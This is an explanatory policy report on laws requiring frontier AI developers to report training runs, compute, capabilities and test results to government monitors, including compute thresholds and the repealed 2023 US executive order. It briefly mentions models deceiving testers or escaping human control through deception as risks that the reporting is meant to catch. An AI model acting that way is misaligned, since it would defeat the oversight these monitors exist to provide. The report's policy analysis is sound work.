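# Mandatory reporting of frontier AI training to risk monitors

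## What a monitor has to see, and why outsiders cannot see it

Mandatory reporting of frontier AI training legally requires the companies that build the most capable AI models to tell a public body what they are training, what the resulting models can do and what has gone wrong. A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable models of its time. Engineers measure its size by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the research institute Epoch AI, the largest known run produced xAI's model Grok 4 and took about 5×10^26 FLOP.

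The case for mandatory reporting starts from the fact that a promise to act on a danger does little good if nobody finds out that the danger has arrived. A monitor is the public body responsible for watching AI risk and raising the alarm. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to act once it is observed. The body that owns a trigger must detect when the condition holds and start the agreed response. To do that, it needs entitlements, meaning legal rights to information that the company cannot withdraw or refuse.

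Suppose a health agency promises an emergency review as soon as an agreed test shows that an AI model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. A company runs the test and finds that its new model can do this. It keeps the model for its own researchers, and no law obliges it to send the result to anyone, so the agency hears nothing and the review never happens. Companies do hold results of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

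### From chip order to release

Before training a model, the developer buys or rents chips, and someone has to build a data center to house them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so construction gives the earliest warning of any stage. It also leaves the largest physical trace.

Outsiders can use that trace to estimate a data center's computing capacity. Analysts at Epoch AI look in satellite images for the cooling units, backup generators and electrical substation that distinguish a data center from a warehouse. They count the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, then use that to estimate how much power the computers draw and how many chips there are. They can check the result against permits for diesel generators, which many local authorities publish. When the analysts had another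 figure for comparison, their cooling estimates fell between 77% and 118% of it, though they had tuned the model partly on those same figures. Mistakes can be large. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. On December 3, 2026, they estimated that they covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%.

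Satellite images can't show whose work the chips are doing. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The terms for any one site are often secret. Chip makers, cloud providers and the developers themselves hold the orders, leases and bills. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI could estimate only that it used the equivalent of between 1.0 and 2.5 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, at the end of 2025.

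Outsiders have to estimate Anthropic's computing capacity from leaks and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at about three quarters of its own. But press reports put Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill at about 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, late growth, or an error in either number could explain the gap.

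Once the chips are running, the developer can begin pretraining, in which a model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of text, images and other data. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The developer knows when the run started, how many operations it has performed and how the model is improving. A cloud provider that rents out the chips can see at least how many are in use and for how long.

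Even a perfect count of a company's chips would not reveal a frontier training run to outsiders, because the company's other computing hides the run even if the company doesn't try to. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final runs behind its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. The same calculation from the stock-market filings of two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, gave 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of the arithmetic is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Serving customers took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so if the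 2024 proportions still held, final runs used something like a twentieth of the total.

Developers could publish their pretraining compute, and many once did. A number of frontier companies stopped in 2024, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure for the systems it covers. The effect shows in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), which audited 62 AI systems. All 35 systems whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download had a public compute estimate. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had none, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Costa chose the systems for an analysis of compute and capability, so the proportions do not describe the whole industry, but the missing estimates are for systems from the companies a monitor would most want to watch.

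According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, Google said that compute figures, combined with other details, could give competitors an idea of its methods. That is a reasonable commercial motive for withholding them, but it leaves the public record well behind the frontier. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so on that trend the largest runs of late 2026 should be several times bigger than Grok 4's, but outsiders have to estimate a figure that the developers know.

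After pretraining, developers refine the model on narrower data, reward good answers and penalize bad ones, alternating this post-training with tests until the results satisfy them. The important facts at this stage are test scores, which show whether the model can find software vulnerabilities, help with a weapon or deceive the people testing it. The developer and any outside testers it invites hold these scores. Satellites cannot detect them, and other outsiders learn them only if the company publishes them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, so a monitor that knew the exact pretraining compute would still be unsure what the finished model can do.

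Companies then use many models internally before releasing them, and some are never released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers using highly capable models to automate their own AI research with limited outside oversight. A monitor would want to know what the model does there, which systems it can change and whether anything has gone wrong. Customers and reviewers notice how a public product behaves, but internal use produces no comparable signals, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). It may also lack a clear starting date, because engineers keep retraining the model, copying it and connecting it to other systems. What the public does learn tends to come from staff, and an official who reads about it in the press learns no more than any other reader. In November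 2026, Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* drew on more than two dozen sources to report a gap between the models' power and the companies' control over them.

Outsiders can see most once a model is released. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Costa found METR's measurement for 26 of the 27 closed systems. Only seven of the 62 systems had both that measurement and a compute estimate, which is very little data for learning how compute turns into ability. The developer still keeps the records of how people use the model. By the time of release, a model may already have been in use inside the company for months. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain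 AI, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed if they had no visibility into development.

### Reports, access, verification and public transparency

Calls for "transparency" about AI conflate four arrangements. Reporting means the company tells the monitor something, access means the monitor sees for itself, verification means the monitor checks what the company has told it, and public transparency means the company tells everyone.

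Under a reporting duty, the company sends the agency its model's score on the pathogen test. With access, the agency's own scientists ask the model the test questions. To verify the score, they might rerun the test or check the raw answers to confirm that the company tested its strongest version with the safeguards switched off. Public transparency would mean publishing the score, so competitors and would-be attackers could read it too.

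Each arrangement has a different weakness. A monitor that only receives reports cannot tell whether they are true. If a monitor has no legal right to access, the company can withdraw it at any time, and a tester who examines one model in June learns nothing about the model that replaces it in August. Verification requires a claim to check, so it does little about a training run that nobody has declared. Published reports tend to contain the least detail because companies know their rivals will read them. Google's objection to publishing compute figures is much weaker against a confidential report to a government. Charnock and colleagues therefore design their list of disclosures about internal models for both public documents and private periodic reports, and weigh the risks of disclosing each kind of information.

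California's frontier AI law, SB 53, combines disclosure by companies with checks by government bodies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents the law as an answer to an "evidence dilemma": early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed, so the state should first make companies produce evidence. That is a sound reason to collect reports, but a trigger requires them sooner. Evidence that arrives six months late can still inform next year's legislation, but it is too late to be useful for showing that a trigger has been met.

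### The early case for government monitoring

The idea that governments should track AI development is older than any of these laws, and it was more modest at first. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that deepfakes, facial recognition and other AI products kept surprising governments, which had no regular source of information beyond convening experts when a problem came up. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about a question at one moment, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement so that officials notice change. They proposed that governments test products on the market for bias and robustness, follow scores on research benchmarks and count publications by field.

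Whittlestone and Clark also proposed early-warning systems. The amount of computation used to develop a language model is directly related to its potential for benefit and harm, so a government that watched where large amounts of compute were in use could learn early who was likely to build the most capable systems. In a footnote, however, they imagined that officials would study what was commercially available and would seek no more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer could get.

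That restriction was workable in 2021, when researchers published openly and an analyst could often estimate a model's compute from the paper that announced it. In 2026 it would leave a monitor with satellite pictures and press leaks. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments failed to act, the information gap between companies and governments would widen, and private interests would fund measurement schemes that suited them. The retreat from publishing compute bears out the first prediction. The second looks only half right. Someone other than government did step in, but 52 of the 71 quantitative findings in Costa's record come from METR, which is a nonprofit. Whittlestone and Clark also worried that a government might set up a measurement body with no connection to the officials who make decisions. Such a body would detect a trigger condition but be unable to report it to those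 officials.

Three years later, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), a group from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers report what outsiders could not observe. Developers would give details of current and upcoming training runs, including architecture, compute, data and training objectives, to government alone. They would share safety test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses with government, independent experts and other developers that contributed reports of their own. Reporting upcoming runs matters most for a monitor, because it would put a run on the record before the model exists.

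Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that reports can leak trade secrets, damage reputations and create legal liability. A duty to disclose safety tests might lead some developers to test less rigorously to avoid finding results they would have to report. Developers may also misreport, by accident or on purpose, and the agency that receives the reports may lack the skill to understand them or the security to protect them. To address these problems under a voluntary scheme, companies could pay a bond and recover it in stages for good-faith participation. A legal scheme could shield honest reporters from liability, fund the receiving agency, punish negligent or deliberate misreporting and use approved auditors to detect it.

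They left the timing open. A report might be due a set number of days before or after deployment, or whenever a model crosses some threshold of capability or risk, which they thought harder to define. A deadline counted from public release would never apply to a model that stays inside the company. They also suggested that developers could begin by reporting voluntarily. Governments would learn a good deal from this, but a company can stop volunteering information, and it has most reason to do so when the news is bad. By 2026, *The Closing Window* treated mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles as the minimum, together with legal protection for employees who speak up.

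## How training compute decides who must report

Lawmakers have to decide which companies must report before anyone knows whether those companies' models are dangerous. Most frontier AI laws base this decision on training compute. A company has to report only if it uses more than a fixed number of operations to train a model.

Compute is attractive as a reporting threshold mainly because a developer can work it out in advance. Developers decide how many chips a very expensive run will use, and for how long, before they start it, whereas they can't get test scores until there is a model to test. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a company as soon as it begins training if it intends to use enough compute. The US Commerce Department's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) would have covered runs that a company planned for the next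 six months.

Compute is also expensive, which keeps the number of reporting companies small. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them rich technology companies. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites the link between compute and benchmark scores as a reason to treat compute as a proxy for capability.

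Training compute is only a proxy for capability, which is what officials care about. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the US order that set the first of these thresholds, defined the models of concern as large, general models that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A company can't check a model against that definition before building it, but it can work out how many operations the training will take.

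### Counting the operations

One way to count starts from the model. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, the computer multiplies each parameter, meaning each learned number in the model, by another number and adds the result to a running total. The Commerce Department's rule counted a multiplication and an addition as two operations, which is the industry's convention. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so:

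training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7×10^13 = 1.02×10^26 FLOP. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this calculation. If this model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, training it on the same data would take 1.02×10^25 FLOP.

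The count can also start from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they run below their peak speed. Utilisation is the share of that peak they reach in practice. A cluster with a combined peak of 10^20 operations a second and 40% utilisation performs 4×10^19 operations a second. It reaches 10^25 operations in 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days, and 10^26 in about 29 days.

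Such a cluster needs roughly 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision, or half as many at 8-bit precision, where each chip is about twice as fast. By November 2026, the largest data center known to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could pass 10^26 operations in about two days.

The two methods should give similar answers for the same run, so a monitor that knew both the model's size and how many hours the chips ran could compare the two estimates. Outsiders use whichever method the public facts allow. Epoch AI estimated 3.8×10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B from its parameters and data, and 2.1×10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 from its hardware and training time.

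### The thresholds in law

The EU figures in this table come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The New York figures come from the amending bill, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois figures come from Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

| Where | Threshold | Who or what it covers |
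|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 to 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | General models |
| US executive order, 2023 to 2025 | More than 10^23 operations | Models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| US executive order, 2023 to 2025 | Peak above 10^20 operations a second | Computing clusters |
| EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP | General-purpose models: basic documentation and copyright duties |
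| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Models with "systemic risk": the heaviest duties |
| California, New York, Illinois | More than 10^26 operations | "Frontier developers" |
| California, New York, Illinois | The same, plus revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | "Large frontier developers", which have further duties |

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, and the example cluster would pass it in 42 minutes. A threshold that low makes sense only if a specialised model can be dangerous at a small fraction of a chatbot's size. Epoch AI found no biology models in its mid-2025 search for models above 10^25 FLOP, so neither the EU's upper threshold nor the states' would have covered one.

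### How many models are over the line

Nobody outside the companies knows how many models exceed these thresholds. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Yet Epoch AI's own mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10^25. That list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25, below the US threshold. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above the threshold at 1.5×10^26, but the likely range is 5×10^25 to 2×10^26.

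The disagreement is less surprising given how Epoch AI made the list. It labels only nine of the 33 estimates "high-precision". It includes eight models without a figure, based on their quality and their developers' resources. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI couldn't rule out that they were above it. By May 2025, Epoch AI had also found at least 324 models that were probably above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23.

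The count of three models above 10^26 is almost certainly too low by now. In 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Epoch AI's data leaves out unannounced models, which a monitor would also need to count.

If the projections are roughly right, a fixed threshold will soon cover many models. Epoch AI's median projection is 235 notable models above 10^26 by 2030, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the research group GovAI, projects between 103 and 306 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. The growth is partly due to cheaper hardware. Chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, so the chips for a 10^26 run cost about a third less each year.

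### Where compute misleads

Epoch AI tested how closely compute and capability are related by estimating models' compute from their benchmark scores. For models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is a fairly close relationship, considering that the reporting thresholds are a factor of ten or more apart, but the estimates can still put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9×10^24 FLOP to train, but Epoch's estimate from its benchmark scores was 1.5×10^25, which is above the EU's upper threshold.

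Epoch AI's test also excluded models less efficient than Meta's Llama 3 family, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. So the result supports using compute to sort models of one generation. It gives much less support to a threshold that stays fixed for years, since an ability that first appears in models above the threshold may later appear in models well below it.

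There are already signs of this. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Earlier GPT releases had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the last. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern, but OpenAI didn't continue it.

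The price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Some of the fall comes from small models doing what only large ones could do before. But cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower the price, so the fall isn't a measure of training efficiency.

Abilities also spread quickly to models that anyone can download. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A monitor that watches only the largest training runs would get some warning of a new ability, but it might have only months before the ability appeared elsewhere.

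#### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Much recent progress has come after pretraining, so it matters whether the count includes later training. California and New York count the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts.) A model that used 9×10^25 operations in pretraining and another 2×10^25 in reinforcement learning would therefore cross the threshold, with a total of 1.1×10^26.

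The proposed federal rule was less clear. It defined training to include fine-tuning, but it applied the threshold to "any AI model training run". A company could have argued that the two runs were separate and that neither reached 10^26. The states' wording rules out that argument, but it requires developers to keep a running total of compute for each model. A model might pass the threshold during a routine update, months after pretraining ended.

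The simple formula also fails for reinforcement learning. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes about six, but the developer may discard many of the model's attempts. If a model with a trillion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens of practice answers, the writing alone takes 2×10^25 operations. To check the total, a monitor would have to know how many tokens the model wrote and how many it learned from.

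Compute thresholds can also miss a company that fine-tunes another company's model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A start-up that downloads a frontier model and spends a few thousand dollars removing its safeguards seems to fall outside the law, however dangerous the result. Counting the original company's compute toward the start-up's total would fix this, but it would also bring in every hobbyist who adapts a large open-weight model.

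#### Distillation

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so that the small model picks up much of the larger one's ability. Training the small model can take little compute because the heavy computation was already done in training the larger one. SB 53's list of what counts as training compute doesn't mention the larger model's compute.

New York tried to address this in the first version of its RAISE Act, which also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, as JD Supra explains. CSIS thinks legislators were reacting to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model from January 2025, and warns that a rule about distillation would miss small, powerful models made in other ways. R1 itself may be an example. CSIS calls it distilled, but Epoch AI records it as a post-trained version of a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. New York dropped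 the provision before the final text.

#### Compute spent after training

None of these thresholds counts the compute used to run a model after training. Letting a model reason for longer, or running many copies at once, can make it more capable without any more training. That is why Epoch AI didn't try to infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores. Epoch also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A monitor can learn from a training threshold that a model exists, but it would have to ask separately how much compute the company uses to run it.

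#### Runs across several sites

Splitting a run between data centers can keep the hardware under the cluster threshold, but the run still counts in full toward a training threshold because operations add up wherever they happen. The proposed federal rule treated machines as one cluster only if data center networking faster than 300 gigabits a second connected them. Two sites that each peaked at 6×10^19 operations a second, with a slower link between them, would both have stayed below the cluster threshold of 10^20. Working together at 40% utilisation, they could still finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 24 days.

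A developer can also stay below the threshold by training for longer, since a single cluster with half the threshold's peak speed needs about 58 days for the same run. Epoch AI expects that developers may spread training across more clusters if they can no longer make runs longer. A register of large clusters can therefore help a monitor find runs, but it can't replace reports from the developers.

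### Other ways to choose who reports

A defender of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms. The threshold determines which developers the monitor questions, and the monitor uses their answers to judge whether a model is dangerous. On that view, catching too many models is a minor fault as long as the report is short. The Commerce Department estimated that its survey would take the new respondents 5,000 hours a year in total. Even split among only 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which costs very little compared with a frontier training run.

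Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and a short form does not prevent it. In the EU, the AI Office can place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk group. An early draft of California's SB 53 included a weaker power. The attorney general could have proposed covering smaller developers, but the legislature would have had to approve the change. According to Crowell & Moring, a 2026 federal order set up a voluntary scheme that has no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose which models to cover.

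Designation is flexible, but officials can designate a small model only if they know about it. A monitor that hears only from companies above the threshold would have to learn about other companies' models through public tests, tips or the press. It would have particular trouble finding unreleased small models.

#### Revenue

A revenue test is easy to apply because companies already keep accounts. It also spares small laboratories that could not afford a compliance department. New York originally defined large developers by their spending on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the state's switch to California's $500 million revenue test.

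Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A new laboratory with billions from investors and nothing on sale could train one of the world's most capable models and still not count as large. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company whose sales rose sharply in January would escape the heavier duties until the following January. In all three states, revenue matters only once a company has passed the compute threshold, so a giant company that trained an extremely capable model with 8×10^25 operations would owe no report on it under these laws.

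#### Research spending

Spending on compute is a closer measure of what a monitor wants to know than the number of operations. The main group of models covered by California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, has no operation threshold. CSIS describes it as covering models that cost more than $5 million in compute, from developers that spent more than $100 million on compute for their models over the previous 12 months.

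Total research spending matters because a company's final training run can be a small part of it, as Epoch AI found for OpenAI. A developer that spent heavily on experiments and then needed only a modest final run would fall below a 10^26 threshold on training compute but exceed a threshold on total spending. The spending threshold looks like the best company-level test for a monitor, since it would also cover a laboratory with no revenue.

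A company that rents chips can use its bill to tell whether it has passed a dollar threshold, but one that owns its data centers has to decide how much of their cost to assign to research, and it could choose a figure that keeps it below the threshold. A dollar threshold also goes out of date, though more slowly than a compute threshold, because frontier training costs have been growing about 3.5-fold a year and frontier training compute about 5-fold.

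#### Thresholds that move

Regulators could instead set the threshold relative to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. Historically, only three notable models in a typical year have been above that threshold, and Epoch AI's median projection for 2030 is 11. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold today would be 5×10^25 FLOP.

But a relative threshold would rise with the frontier, so older models would no longer have to be reported even if they were as dangerous as before. A developer also couldn't be sure whether a planned run would be covered, since that would depend on what its rivals were secretly training. A monitor would do better to require a short report above a low, fixed threshold and impose the heavier duties above a moving one.

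Someone has to revise the compute thresholds. Arnold and Bernardo argued in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that a capable body should regularly update which models a law covers. The 2023 executive order gave this job to the Secretary of Commerce. Amendments to SB 1047, as described by the California State Assembly, would have let a new state office change the definition of a covered model from 2027.

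Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, favouring tests that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, but the threshold of 10^26 operations will stay in force until the legislature votes to change it.

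## The 2023 US executive order and its repeal

The US government required reports on frontier training for less than a year. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from AI companies. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had made the reporting requirement a permanent rule.

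### What the order made companies report

Section 4.2 of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), covered companies building "dual-use foundation models", its term for large general models that could be dangerous. The dangers it listed included help with weapons, automated cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, so a company could not avoid reporting by training its model to refuse dangerous requests.

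Companies had to report once they showed an intent to develop such a model. They had to describe current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. This protection matters because an intruder who tampers with training might plant a flaw that later tests miss.

Companies also had to report who owned the model's weights, who possessed them and how the company protected them. The owner and the holder can differ, for instance when a developer stores its weights on a cloud provider's machines or gives a partner a copy. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission, so a monitor needs to know where the copies are.

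Finally, companies had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and describe what they had done about the problems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for the government, had 270 days to produce guidance on these tests, but the first reports were due after 90 days. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

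Section 4.2 didn't require companies to test their models. A company that had never tested its model on the pathogen questions had no results to report. This could discourage companies from testing, a perverse incentive that Kolt and colleagues worried about. Until the guidance came out, each company also chose its own test methods, so officials would have struggled to compare results across companies.

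The order separately required anyone, including an individual, who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to disclose its existence, location and computing power. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, the owner of a cluster and the developer using it would often have filed separately. Officials could then have looked for clusters that were big enough for a frontier training run but matched no declared run. They would have needed to ask follow-up questions, because the order did not require owners to report who used a cluster.

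### Foreign customers of American clouds

Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would have had to identify the customer and disclose the training run, at a minimum.

Because some foreign customers buy from resellers, the rule would have required US providers to cut off any foreign reseller that did not report such runs to them, and to pass the reports they received on to Commerce. A second rule would have required resellers to verify their customers' identities and keep records of their addresses, payment details and logins.

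The rule for cloud providers was the only part of section 4.2 that had someone other than the developer report a training run. A cloud provider has less reason than the developer to hide a run, but the rule covered only foreign customers. If an American company rented the same machines for the same run, the government relied on that company to report it.

The order's interim test for foreign runs was also narrower. An American developer's model counted if its training used enough operations, wherever they took place, while a foreign customer's model counted only if it used that many on a single cluster above the size threshold, inside one data center. A foreign customer could therefore have avoided the duty by splitting the run between two smaller sites.

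The cloud duty had a separate legal basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The relevant emergency, declared in April 2015, concerned foreign cyberattacks.

### The power to survey industry

Biden required the domestic reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct American industry for national defense. The president can use it to put defense contracts ahead of a company's other orders and to help pay for new production.

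Section 705 of the Act lets the president demand reports, require companies to keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony whenever this is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. The section expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support national defense. A 2012 executive order had delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which gave it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that also runs export controls.

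These are strong powers for a monitor. BIS could in principle have inspected a company's test records as well as receiving its summary of them, but the rule it proposed relied on written notices and answers.

The Act's purpose constrained BIS more than its powers did. BIS had to justify the AI reports as a study of the defense industry, and it made that argument in the Federal Register when it proposed the rule. It said that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI to make their equipment more maneuverable and accurate, and that makers of satellites and radar use it to pick out signals from noise. BIS argued that the government therefore needs to know how many companies can build the strongest models, and whether it should encourage more companies to do so. The government also needs to know whether the models are reliable, because a failure in military equipment can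 kill people, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Finally, it needs the results of companies' tests for dangerous capabilities to prepare for adversaries who use such models to develop weapons.

Most of this reasoning is about the government's need, as a customer, for a dependable supplier. Only the last step concerns the dangers a risk monitor is meant to watch. Even there, BIS said it would use the results to decide whether to invest in the defense industry or improve safeguards against theft and misuse. The proposed rule would have given BIS the information needed to trigger a response, but it did not commit BIS to any particular action if a company reported that its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

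### From a survey to a proposed rule

BIS sent out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Three days later, Boak (2024) covered the new reporting requirement in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

The survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning potentially dangerous models. This is a reasonable way to start when the leading developers are well known, but it would miss a company that had kept its plans quiet. A single survey also goes out of date as soon as a company plans another training run. The rule BIS proposed on September 11, 2024, addressed both problems by requiring companies to report every quarter without being asked.

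The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, and anyone located in the United States. Nonprofits were covered, and universities could be. The rule also covered American companies' foreign branches, so a company could not have avoided reporting by training a model at one. A subsidiary incorporated abroad seems to fall outside the definition, which would have left a loophole.

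These people and organizations had to file if they passed the threshold for a training run or a cluster. According to BIS, the general threshold in September 2024 was above "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule mostly applied to models that did not exist yet. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data.

#### The quarterly cycle

Companies would have emailed notices to BIS by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. Each notice would have covered the quarter just ended and plans for the next six months.

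Suppose a developer decides in March to begin a training run on September 1. Its April 15 notice has to list the run, because that notice covers plans up to October 15. BIS then sends questions, which the developer has to answer within 30 days, or by May 31 if they arrive on May 1. If BIS finds the answers incomplete, the developer has 14 days to complete them, and BIS can repeat this step until it is satisfied. If BIS only wants an answer clarified, the developer has seven days, though it can ask for more time. Even if BIS used every step once, it could have complete answers well before September.

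The questions would have covered the three subjects in Biden's order: training and its security, the weights, and red-team results. BIS added a fourth, other information about safety and reliability or about risks to national security, but described all four as requirements of the order. The addition could have been very useful to a monitor because it was broad enough to let BIS ask about accidents or a model's use inside the company, neither of which the order had listed.

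After reporting a run or cluster, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. BIS would therefore have noticed if a company suddenly stopped filing.

#### What could happen between filings

The cycle works well for a run planned far in advance, but much less well for a sudden one. If a developer decides on April 20 to start a run on May 1 and finishes it by the end of June, its first notice is due on July 15. Even if BIS replies that day, the developer has until August 14 to answer. The largest data centers of 2026 can pass the threshold in a few days, so a run could easily start and finish between two notices.

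Test results could take just as long to reach BIS. If a company found on August 20 that its model could help a novice make a pathogen, just after answering BIS's summer questions, it would have no duty to alert BIS then. Its next notice would be due on October 15, and if BIS sent questions that day, the answers would be due on November 14, 86 days after the discovery. That would be far too late for the results to serve as a trigger.

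The text of the regulation required companies to give notice of training runs and clusters, so a model already in use inside a company might not have prompted any new questions. A developer that finished a run, used the model for its own research and started nothing else could have confirmed for the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report. BIS did write in its introduction to the rule that companies would report changes to their earlier information. That might have covered a new internal use, but BIS should have made this explicit in the regulation itself.

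#### Confidentiality

BIS would have treated everything companies sent as confidential. Section 705 forbids the government to disclose such information unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. That should have made companies more willing to report frankly, but BIS could not have published a company's alarming test result unless the president made that determination.

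### Objections to the scheme

BIS took public comments until October 11, 2024. It asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store the data.

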